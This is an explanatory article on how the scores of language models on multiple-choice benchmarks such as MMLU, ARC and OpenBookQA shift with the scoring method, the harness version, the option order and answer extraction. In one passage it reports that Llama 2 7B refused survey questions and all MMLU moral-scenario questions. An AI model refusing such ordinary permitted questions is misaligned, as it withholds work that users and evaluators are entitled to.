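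### Falcon ahead in one program and behind in two

These are the MMLU scores, in percent, for five of the eight models:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B beats LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points in the old harness but loses to it by 7.8 points in the original code and 6.6 in HELM. It also trails the smaller LLaMA-30B in the original code and HELM, but not in the old harness. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B scores about one point above guessing in the original code and eight points above it in the old harness.

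Hugging Face describes someone who trains a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, scores it with the harness, compares the 48.8% with the published figure and wrongly concludes that the training has failed.

The old harness also narrowed the range of scores. The eight models' scores run from 25.4% to 63.6% in the original code but only from 33.3% to 52.7% in the old harness, where the strong models scored lower and most of the weak ones scored higher.

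### Why the order changed

Biderman and colleagues looked at what GPT-NeoX-20B, one of the weak models, wrote when it saw lettered options, and concluded that it scored at chance because it failed to follow the task and the answer format. The model had some knowledge of the subject matter, since it got 72.4% on ARC Easy with option-text scoring.

It is less certain why the old harness helped these models. One plausible explanation is that the text of an answer carries information that the letter doesn't. A model that gives all four letters about the same probability may still give the text of the right answer a somewhat higher probability than the text of the wrong ones. For a strong model, the text may mostly add noise, as in the table with "Zygote", where the length of the options outweighs a correct preference for A. Hugging Face did not test either idea.

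Later results fit this explanation. Biderman and colleagues compared letter scoring with the Hybrid method on MMLU without solved examples, using a later version of the harness:

| Model | Letter scoring | Hybrid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 24.5 | 27.6 | +3.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 29.1 | +3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3 | 39.8 | −1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.6 | 48.3 | −10.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.1 | 59.7 | −7.4 |

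The margins of error are at most 0.8 points. The two models scoring at chance gained, and the three that could already use the letters lost.

But the strength of a model does not fully explain Falcon's lead. Falcon-40B and LLaMA-30B scored similarly with the original code, yet in the old harness Falcon lost 3.1 points and LLaMA lost 12.7. A software fault may account for part of the difference. In the forum thread, a user reported that the harness mishandled the split between the prompt and the answer when tokenizing text. The fault seemed to affect only LLaMA models, and the user said a later version raised their scores by about five points on average. Hugging Face's comparison changed the whole program, so it can't separate the effect of this fault from that of the scoring rule.

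Another possible reason is that, according to Biderman and colleagues, the developers of Falcon and GPT-NeoX used the Hybrid method when they released their models. If they also used those scores to make decisions during training, the method would favour their models, but this is a guess.

The original code and HELM differ by at most 2.4 points on any of the eight models, so the most probable token was probably one of the letters most of the time. With identical prompts, HELM's score could never be higher than the original's. If the right letter is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, it is also more probable than the other three letters, so it earns the point under both rules. Yet five of the eight models scored higher in HELM, Falcon-7B by 2.4 points. Those extra points must come from something other than the scoring rule, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the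 solved examples.

Readers disagreed over which rule was fairer. In thomwolf's *MMLU blog post discussion*, one reader defended HELM, arguing that a test is unrealistic if a model can pass a question it would never answer correctly in a chat. Another called HELM broken because most chat models begin with a conversational phrase rather than a letter. (Researchers have directly tested whether a chat model's most probable letter matches its written answer.) Hugging Face considered choosing the program with the highest average score, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. It thought this was the original code, but HELM has the highest average in its own table, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Hugging Face also worried that comparing only the four letters might help weak models too much.

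### The same items under five scoring methods

The three MMLU programs differed in several ways at once. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, made a more controlled comparison by applying five scoring methods to one set of items. The items test whether a reader understands what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony, metaphor or indirect requests. The set has seven kinds of item, with 20 to 40 of each, and human answers for all of them.

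The five methods were:

- **Free generation.** The model wrote up to 50 tokens without seeing the options, and the researchers judged by hand whether the text matched the right option.
- **Option-text scoring**, with and without corrections for length and for how probable an option is in general.
- **Letter scoring**, with all the options in the prompt.
- **Rating.** The model rated each option on a five-point scale, and the score was the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave to each point.
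- **Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the method picks the option whose embedding is closest to that of the prompt.

Letter scoring gave the best results for three of the four models: text-davinci-002, LLaMA-2 7B and FLAN-T5-XL. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free generation was slightly better than any other method, and option-text scoring also beat letter scoring. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct with free generation had the highest accuracy in the study. The best method for text-davinci-002 also depended on the kind of item, with free generation, option-text scoring and letter scoring each best on some kinds.

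Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did well at free generation because its training made its answers coherent and relevant, and training on human feedback may have made its probabilities less reliable. They did not test either suggestion. They advise against the rating method, which takes more computation and gave no better results, even though they reported it with whichever wording of the scale worked best for each model.

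The choice of method seemed to matter more for weak models than for strong ones, though the researchers judged this by looking at the plots. The methods also differ in more than scoring, since only letter scoring shows the model all the options, which can change the result on its own. The study covers one small set of English items, but it is still good evidence that a researcher who tries several methods and reports one can change the conclusion without intending to mislead anyone. Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend more preregistration, which means committing to an analysis before seeing the results.

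### A changed harness and a standard set of runs

Contributors to the harness rewrote its MMLU test to work like the original code, and others fixed the fault that affected LLaMA. Hugging Face reran the LLaMA-based models in July 2023 and updated the leaderboard. A member of the leaderboard team confirmed in thomwolf's thread that its MMLU score was still a simple average over the 57 subjects, whereas the original code counts every question equally, so subjects with more questions weigh more. Biderman and colleagues say the choice of average can move a score by several points.

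The leaderboard also gave developers a reason to train for its format. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match details such as the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness.

In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang at Stanford tried to make scores comparable by running 25 models themselves in 2024. They used all 57 subjects, gave every model the same five solved examples per subject, and required it to write the letter of its answer. They could not use probabilities for every model because some interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not provide them. They also published every prompt and every answer.

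One reason for the project was that companies had compared scores from different methods. Google had compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04%, from a special procedure involving written reasoning, with GPT-4's score from ordinary five-example prompts. With ordinary prompts, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

Here are six of the 25 models, in percent:

| Model | Developer's figure | Mai and Liang | Difference |
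|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 73.4 | 74.4 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

All eight models available only through a company's interface scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored half a point higher than reported, on average. PaLM 2 Unicorn was ahead of Llama 3 70B in the developers' figures but behind it in the new ones. Mai and Liang don't explain the pattern, but they note that the scores in the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 papers came from internal versions that outsiders could not test. Developers of closed models may also have chosen prompts that suited their own models.

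The prompts also differed slightly between models. For Claude 2, Anthropic's interface accepted only prompts in its own conversational format. Claude 3 answered in full sentences despite the five examples, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to reply with a single letter.

Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard in June 2024. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives the main reasons, which were that the old benchmarks had become too easy, some models had probably trained on the test questions, and some benchmarks contained errors. For example, the scoring program for GSM8K's maths problems cut off a model's answer at the first colon. This hurt models that wrote long explanations, and some models that later did well on harder maths had scored zero. The team had also kept to one version of the harness so that all models were treated the same, but people running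 newer versions got different results from the leaderboard's.

The new version used six harder benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with ten options per question, and rescaled each score so that guessing counts as zero. Hugging Face later rescored all 3,751 submitted models because the program that checked answers to difficult maths problems was faulty (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, by the newsletter writer tairc, reports that the average score on those problems rose by 4.66 points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. A month later burtenshaw, of Hugging Face, announced the leaderboard's retirement. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it among archived projects, with over 11,000 models evaluated since 2023.

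### Scores that still depend on the program

Developers still write their own versions of MMLU. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal program that takes the model's most probable token and strips any spaces. If the result is not A, B, C or D, the program picks the most probable of those four letters. The first step resembles HELM's rule, but the fallback makes the program almost the same as the original rule. If the most probable token is one of the four letters, it is also the most probable of the four, and otherwise the program compares the four anyway. Only the handling of spaces can make a difference. LFM2's developers chose this design because stricter programs can miss correct answers over formatting, so its scores are not directly comparable with HELM's.

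Rerunning a benchmark with the same software doesn't always give the same result either. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older models and compared each answer's score with HELM's official records. On one benchmark, the official and new runs had no examples in common despite using the same settings and random seed, because an update to pandas, a widely used data-processing library, had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. On another, the official records for one model contained only empty answers and zero scores. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which the program treated as the end of the answer. The new run used different serving software, produced text and earned some points.

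Perplexity can also depend on the program that computes it. Batzner and colleagues report perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79 for Llama-2-7B on the same text. The total log-likelihood is identical, but one program divides it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

The ranking of models can change too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares new runs of 14 benchmarks with HELM's published results for the three models that both had tested. The new runs used no solved examples and picked tokens partly at random, whereas HELM used examples and always took the most probable token. On four of the benchmarks, the three models ranked differently, and the two sets of scores typically differed by about 25 points. The researchers excluded those four because they took a change in ranking to mean that the scores reflect something other than ability.

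The old MMLU results are still used as data, though they come from different methods. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines the Open LLM Leaderboard's probabilities with HELM's written answers for 22 models, in a statistical model that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The researchers assume that both sources measure the same ability but acknowledge that they cannot check this from the records. A proper check would need both kinds of score from the same copy of each model, with matched prompts.

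## ARC Challenge: what changes when the model sees all the options

All three programs in the MMLU dispute showed the model the full list of options. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science, many laboratories hid the options at first and later began to show them, and this moved scores much further than the differences between the MMLU programs had. ARC has an easier part, ARC Easy, with 2,376 test questions, and a harder part, ARC Challenge, with 1,172. (It is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.)

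Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, scored models on ARC with both methods. With option-text scoring, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 64% on ARC Challenge. With letter scoring it got 93%. On OpenBookQA the same change took it from 48% to 89%. The version of the paper published a year later, *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging* (2025), gives figures for eight models, in percent:

| Model | Options hidden: Challenge | Options hidden: Easy | Options shown: Challenge | Options shown: Easy |
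|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 67 | 86 | 95 | 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63 | 83 | 95 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 59 | 77 | 94 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 84 | 93 | 98 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 60 | 82 | 93 | 97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67 | 86 | 91 | 97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 80 | 82 | 93 |

The ranking changes too. Mixtral 8x7B comes third when the options are hidden and seventh when they are shown.

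Borchmann concludes that ARC Challenge looked hard mainly because of the scoring method, since its gap to ARC Easy shrinks as much as sixfold once the models see the options. Some of that shrinkage is arithmetic, because two scores close to 100% can't be far apart. With hidden options, Llama 3.1 70B gets 36% of the Challenge questions and 16% of the Easy ones wrong. With visible options, it gets 7% and 2% wrong. All eight models still have an error rate at least twice as high on ARC Challenge as on ARC Easy when they see the options. So the Challenge questions are harder for the models, though by much less than the scores with hidden options suggested.

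### Why the puppy always gets the same score

Borchmann's example is the question "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" among the options. A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, and a wrong one if they are a horse and an elephant. In option-text scoring, the model processes only the question and the word "puppy", so it gives "puppy" the same probability in both cases.

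Suppose (with invented numbers) that after this question the model gives "chicken" a probability of 0.0004, "puppy" 0.0002 and "lizard" 0.00005. The evaluator then takes "chicken" as the model's answer. The model may well have learned what each animal weighs, but these numbers measure how likely each word is to follow the question in a text, and people writing about great mass rarely mention puppies. The method would work if the probabilities happened to rise with the animals' weight. They probably do to some extent, since "elephant" is a likelier answer than "lizard", and Borchmann accepts that the method can partly work on such questions.

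In letter scoring, the probability of "C" can depend on how the puppy compares with the chicken, because both are in the prompt.

Normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because each option's score still doesn't depend on the other options. In a rough comparison from Borchmann's runs on OpenBookQA, Llama 3 70B scored 48.6% with hidden options and a correction for length, 59.4% with hidden options and a correction for common wordings, and 88.4% with visible options. The correction for common wordings closed about 11 points of the 40-point gap between the length-corrected score and the score with visible options.

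### How many questions need a comparison

Other questions can be answered one option at a time. For "Which of these items contains only a solution?", a person can rule out "a jar of pickles" without knowing the other options. Borchmann estimates that 21% of ARC Easy questions and 31% of ARC Challenge questions are hard to answer this way.

The estimate comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which labelled the questions in batches of 20. Borchmann included examples of both kinds in the prompt. He reports no human check of the labels, and one of his examples contradicts itself. He puts a question about what happens to rock that touches an igneous intrusion among those that need the list of options, but explains that one can easily check each option. GPT-4o also seems to have been influenced by words such as "best". It labelled "Which best describes the structure of an atom?" as needing the other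 options, though a chemistry teacher could judge any one description on its own. Exam writers use "best" and "most likely" out of habit, so the estimate may be too high.

The labels are also a poor guide to which questions option-text scoring handles badly. Under Borchmann's prompt, "Photosynthesis occurs in which of these organisms?" counts as answerable without the list, because one can check whether a given organism photosynthesises. But option-text scoring only measures how probable "moss" is as the next word, and the name of any other plant would be just as correct.

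Comparison questions can't explain the whole gain. If 31% of the questions need the list of options and a model guesses on those without it, the model gets about a quarter of them right, so even perfect answers with the list would add only about 23 points. Llama 3.1 70B gained 29 points, and Qwen 2.5 32B gained 35, which is more than the 31 points possible even if it had missed all of those questions without the list. The rest must come from questions that GPT-4o considered answerable without the options. Competing wordings probably account for part of it, and clues in the options may account for more. Borchmann doesn't report accuracy separately for the two kinds of question, which would have tested this directly.

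Lee and colleagues found the same large effect in their 22 models, which averaged 41.5% on ARC Challenge with option-text scoring and 77.8% with letter scoring. To test whether people can tell which questions need the list of options, they wrote rules based on the form of a question, sending most "which" questions to letter scoring and unfinished sentences to option-text scoring. They then trained a small classifier on questions labelled by these rules to choose the method for each test question. On ARC Challenge this was 3.5 points worse, on average, than using the better method for every question, and on OpenBookQA it was 17 points worse. Human intuitions about which questions need a comparison are therefore a weak guide to how models perform, which is another reason to treat the 31% as a rough figure.

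### Working out which method a laboratory used

Laboratories rarely said which method they had used. Borchmann therefore ran 12 base models with both and checked which result was closer to the published score. Here are eight of them:

| Model | Published score | Measured, options hidden | Measured, options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 |
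| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7 | 59.9 | 83.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 59.0 | 60.1 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 92.4 | 70.3 | 92.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4 | 47.3 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 65.8 | 90.0 |

The scores measured with the options hidden and with them visible are about 20 points or more apart, and the published score is nearly always within two points of one of them. Borchmann argues that the only other prompt change that could move a score that far is asking the model to reason in writing first, which a laboratory would surely have reported. In the Llama, Mixtral and DeepSeek families, the older model's published score fits the one measured with hidden options, and the newer model's fits the one measured with visible options.

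The gap is largest for Google's Gemma 2 27B, at 5.6 points. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath, Ferret and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 71.4 score and lists 25 solved examples as the setting for this test. Borchmann's run apparently used none, which may explain the difference.

Documents from Meta confirm the inference for Llama. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* describes a prompt that has 25 solved examples and shows all the choices, with the answer scored by comparing the likelihoods of the letters. By the published scores, Llama 3 70B was 35.5 points better than Llama 2 70B. In Borchmann's runs, the improvement was 6.8 points with the options hidden and 11.7 with them visible. In the model card released with Llama 3 in April 2024, Meta gave new scores for the older models. Llama 2 70B scored 85.3% and Llama 3 70B scored 93.0%, a gain of 7.7 points. Most of the 35.5-point difference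 therefore came from the change of method.

Borchmann calls the switch silent, which is a little harsh, since Meta documented its method and compared its own models fairly. But Meta didn't note beside the 85.3 in the card that Llama 2's own report had given 57.4, so anyone who took the older figure from that report would have overestimated the progress.

Comparisons between different companies' models could go wrong in the same way. In the published figures, Alibaba's Qwen 14B was 27 points ahead of Llama 2 70B, a model five times its size. In Borchmann's runs, it was 7 points ahead when the models saw all the options and 10 points behind when they didn't.

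On OpenBookQA, a change of scoring method made a newer model look worse. Meta published 60.2% for Llama 2 70B and 47.6% for Llama 3 70B, but Borchmann's runs reproduce the first number only with the correction for common wordings and the second only without it. When the options are hidden and both models are scored the same way, Llama 2 and Llama 3 are almost tied, at 48.8% and 48.6% without the correction and 60.0% and 59.4% with it. When the options are shown, Llama 3 leads by 88.4% to 73.0%, an improvement that option-text scoring did not show.

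In the forum thread *Can someone reproduce the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models?*, damoict reported getting around 60% on ARC Challenge with large models for which Meta claimed about 95%. Another user got about 56% for Llama 3 8B Instruct with the LM Evaluation Harness. The harness's standard version of ARC doesn't show the model the answer options, which probably explains the difference.

### When to show the options

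Borchmann recommends showing the options in nearly all multiple-choice tests. One reason is that people who take such tests see the options, so human scores are comparable only if the model sees them too. On OpenBookQA, people score 92%, while Qwen 2.5 72B scores 47% with hidden options and 96% with visible ones. The claim that models beat people on this test needs some caution, because the questions have been public since 2018 and Borchmann doesn't check whether the models had trained on them. On Social IQa, showing the options narrows the gap between people and the best model from about 23 points to 5. Borchmann notes that other researchers had cited such a gap as a sign that models might lack social intelligence. Showing the options also removes the need to choose a normalisation method and allows comparisons with models whose owners disclose only the written answer.

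He names two main drawbacks of showing the model all the options. Their order can affect the answer, and the model may find it easier to exploit patterns in them. He considers both drawbacks smaller than the benefits but doesn't measure either. Llama 3.1 70B's 64% score understates what it knows, but its 93% score may overstate it because of the second drawback, since a model that can't produce the answer may still reach it by eliminating implausible options.

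Showing all the options can also understate what weak models know. GPT-NeoX-20B scored at chance on MMLU when scored on answer letters, although it knew some of the material. Borchmann's runs include no model that weak.

Hiding the options still makes sense when the question is a text to continue. Borchmann's examples are HellaSwag, WinoGrande and LAMBADA (where the model predicts the last word of a passage). He also sees no reason to show the options for yes-or-no questions such as BoolQ's, where there is nothing to compare. But *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped BoolQ from its tests because models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

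Borchmann counts PIQA among the tests that should show the options, but the models Lee and colleagues tested averaged 60.3% on it with letter scoring and 78.0% with option-text scoring. Each PIQA item gives a practical goal and two ways of reaching it, so it reads much like a text to continue. Hiding the options therefore seems better for PIQA, at least when the prompt has no solved examples.

### What recent reports state

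Some developers now describe their method fully. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), the prompt contains the options, and the model writes at most eight tokens, choosing the most probable token each time. To count as correct, the answer must begin with the right label. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests for Finnish, runs its translated ARC Challenge both with and without the options, using five prompts for each. *OPEN-1B* (2026) also uses both methods and reports the better score, following OLMES.

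*TuringLLM* (2026) uses the same prompts and answer extraction for every model and scores written answers, but it uses a development set of only 295 questions. At an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 points either way, twice that of the full test.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) calls the multiple-choice version of the benchmark "ARC MC". Six of the ten models it compares score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. This may be one reason ARC no longer appears in the bibliography of Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

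Other papers don't say outright whether the model saw the options. *Float8@2bits* (2026) gives only the harness's name for the test, the software version and the number of solved examples, which is enough for a reader who knows that the harness hides the options by default. *K2-V2* (2025) reports using perplexity-based multiple choice with 25 examples, which could mean either method. For rival models, its developers use the best score they could find or reproduce, so the comparison may mix scores from both methods.

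Kamath and colleagues list the method for Gemma 3 as "scoring", with 25 examples and normalisation by characters, and give 70.6% for Gemma 3 27B. This is close to Gemma 2's score, so the prompt probably didn't list the options. A reader who compares it with the 78.6% that Meta reports for Llama 3 8B could easily conclude that a model less than a third of the size is better at school science.

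## Chat models: the most probable letter against the answer they write

Letter scoring assumes that the letter with the highest probability is the answer the model would give in writing. Developers train chat models to write answers, so an evaluator can check this assumption by running both methods on the same questions and counting how often the answers match.

### Ten models, compared question by question

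Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, made the comparison for ten open models. They used MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Belebele (questions about short passages, in many languages). For each question they recorded three answers:

- the letter with the highest probability after the words "The correct answer is"
- the whole option with the highest likelihood when the list is in the prompt, much like the Hybrid method of the old MMLU harness
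- the option the model chose in a freely written reply

Agreement is the share of questions on which a probability method and the written reply pick the same option, right or wrong. Two programs guessing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time. The table gives the results for letters in seven of the models, in percent:

| Model | MMLU agreement | MMLU accuracy, letter | MMLU accuracy, written | TruthfulQA agreement | Belebele agreement |
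|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 25.2 | 24.8 | 37.1 | 42.2 | 56.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 38.5 | 52.8 | 38.2 | 70.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.2 | 36.2 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 83.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 69.3 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 66.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 81.4 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 76.4 | 60.1 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 80.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 84.5 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 78.1 | 93.4 |

On MMLU, LLaMA-1-7B's most probable letter matches its written answer no more often than chance. In the LLaMA-2 family, the two match more often for the chat versions than for the base versions, but for Mistral they match slightly less often for the chat version.

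The two scoring methods can give similar accuracies and still disagree on many questions. LLaMA-2-7B-chat scores 41.3% by its most probable letter and 40.0% by the answer it writes, but the two answers differ on 18.6% of the questions. The accuracies are close because about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

One MMLU item asks which of two people did something clearly wrong: a driver who braked to avoid a ball, or a parent who taught the children the xylophone. Probability scoring picked the option that condemns only the parent. In writing, the model condemned only the driver. (Neither did anything wrong.)

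On TruthfulQA, the most probable letter matched the written answer less often than on MMLU for five of the ten models and more often for the other five. For LLaMA-2-7B, agreement fell from 69.3% to 26.4%. Scoring whole options gave much lower agreement, below 30% for seven models. On Belebele, where the passage contains the answer, letter agreement was higher than on MMLU for nine of the ten models. The methods probably disagree mostly on questions where no option is clearly the most probable.

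Lyu and colleagues also added solved examples to the prompts they used to measure answer probabilities in four models, and agreement with the written answers fell for all four. The prompts for the written answers had no examples, so part of this drop may reflect the difference between the prompts.

### "Sure" and other first tokens

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, looked at why the two answers differ. They gave six chat models each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and compared the most probable letter at the start of the reply with the choice in the full reply. These are the MMLU results, with an instruction to give only a single letter:

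| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

Letter scoring underrates all six models, and by the most where the mismatch is large.

One cause is the way chat models open a reply. *Look at the Text*, the follow-up study by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), gives an example that begins "Sure!" and then wrongly gives the least common multiple of 4 and 10 as 40, option C (the right answer is 20). Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the first position "Sure" has a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.004 and "C" 0.002. The evaluator would record A, the most probable letter, although the model was about to write "Sure" and then choose C. Gemma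 7B usually starts by repeating "Answer:", so the letter is the third token. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore read Gemma's probabilities there, which made the letters slightly more robust, though still less so than the written answers.

Refusals also cause mismatches. When a model declines to answer, an evaluator who reads only probabilities still records a letter. On 414 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, Llama 2 7B refused up to about half the time, and its mismatch rate reached 66.2%. The 70-billion-parameter version's mismatch rate was as low as 13.3%. Llama 2 7B also refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios, about 6% of the test, so its written score on them is zero regardless of its letter probabilities.

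Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch on the survey questions for five of the six models. Showing a sample question with "Answer: C" increased it for most of them. With that sample, C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

The two groups' results differ for some models. For LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the agreement that Lyu and colleagues report implies a mismatch of 18.6%, while Wang and colleagues measured 51.4%. The prompts probably explain much of this, since a letter is a natural next token after "The correct answer is" but a much less natural way to open a chat reply. For Mistral's 7B chat model, however, the mismatch is higher in Lyu and colleagues' results, at 60.8%, than in Wang and colleagues', at 10.2% or 15.1% depending on the version. A mismatch rate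 therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

### Extracting the choice from the text

A written answer is only as good a standard as the program that reads it. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies to the survey questions by hand and tested several ways of extracting the choice:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% |
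| Mistral 7B, four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

With the string matcher, nearly half the extracted choices would have been wrong, and an evaluator would have counted many of them as the model's mistakes. A small amount of labelling fixes most of the problem. Classifiers also transfer fairly well. Those that Wang and colleagues trained on survey replies usually lost one to four points of accuracy on MMLU replies.

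The method used to extract the answer from the model's text may still change scores slightly. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, both studies report 34.9% when scoring the most probable letter, but they report 41.0% and 43.1% when scoring the written answer.

### Moving the right answer to another letter

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. In one experiment they moved the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question. The table shows accuracy in percent:

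| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B scores 14 points below GPT-3.5 with the answer options in their original order, but three points above it when the correct answer is always A. On 1,000 questions where each letter was correct equally often, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5's interface returned only text, so its scores come from the letters it wrote, which can also depend on the order of the options.

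A preference for A could be a preference for the letter itself or for whatever comes first. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues computed the recall for each letter, the share of questions the model gets right when that letter is correct. A model with no preference should have similar recalls for all four letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation of the recalls was 5.5 points. It stayed at 5.1 when they shuffled the labels, so that "B" might mark the first option or the last. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels and had the model write out the option's text. Most of the bias therefore came from the labels.

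Removing the option labels is a poor remedy for bias in the open models, because the evaluator then has to compare the likelihoods of the options' texts, and accuracy usually fell. The remaining bias varied a lot between models.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, emphasise the position of the options instead. They tested GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions, and used the right answers to look for the best and worst order of the options. On a test of logical deduction, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the normal order, 84.2% in the worst and 97.3% in the best. InstructGPT scored 64.0%, 24.6% and 98.7%.

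These gaps of 13 and 74 points measure how many answers can change with the order of the options, but a single shuffle would not change the score that much. With three options per question, a program guessing at random would get about 91% of the questions right in at least one of the six possible orders and almost none right in all six, a gap of about 91 points. A large gap may therefore mean only that the model is unsure.

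Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think that when a model is unsure between two or three options, it chooses one partly because of its position. For example, both models gave different answers in different orders to a question about what most items in shops are even when on sale, where the options include "overpriced" and "expensive". Zheng and colleagues rightly object that this study never separated position from label. But position does matter on its own in some cases. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) reports that answers changed significantly when the researchers kept the right answer at D and only swapped the first two options.

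### Averaging over orders

The obvious remedy is to ask each question in several orders and average the probability that each option receives, whatever its letter:

$$P_{\text{avg}}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}} P(\text{letter of } o \text{ in order } I \mid q, I)$$

Suppose a question has two options and the model is biased towards the letter A. When the right answer is at A, the model gives A 0.70 and B 0.30. When the right answer is at B, the model gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, and gets the question wrong. Averaged over the two orders, the right answer gets (0.70 + 0.45)/2 = 0.575 and the wrong answer gets 0.425, so averaging selects the right answer.

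Testing every order of the options takes 24 runs per question for four options and 120 for five. Rotating the list so that each option gets each letter once takes only four or five. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka instead took a majority vote over ten random orders, which raised InstructGPT's scores by 1 to 8 points and GPT-4's by 0 to 2, but took ten runs per question instead of one.

Zheng and colleagues reduced the number of runs with PriDe, which estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small share of the questions and then corrects the rest. If 5% of four-option questions get all four rotations, the test needs only 1.15 runs per question on average. Over a full rotation, each option appears once under each letter, so the options contribute equally to every letter's average log probability, and any remaining difference is the model's preference for the letter. In the example,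 the averages correspond to a preference of 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B. Dividing by these numbers turns 0.55 and 0.45, which wrongly favored A, into 0.88 and 1.21, so B wins. Contextual calibration makes a similar division, but it estimates the preference from a placeholder instead of real questions.

### Are written answers more robust?

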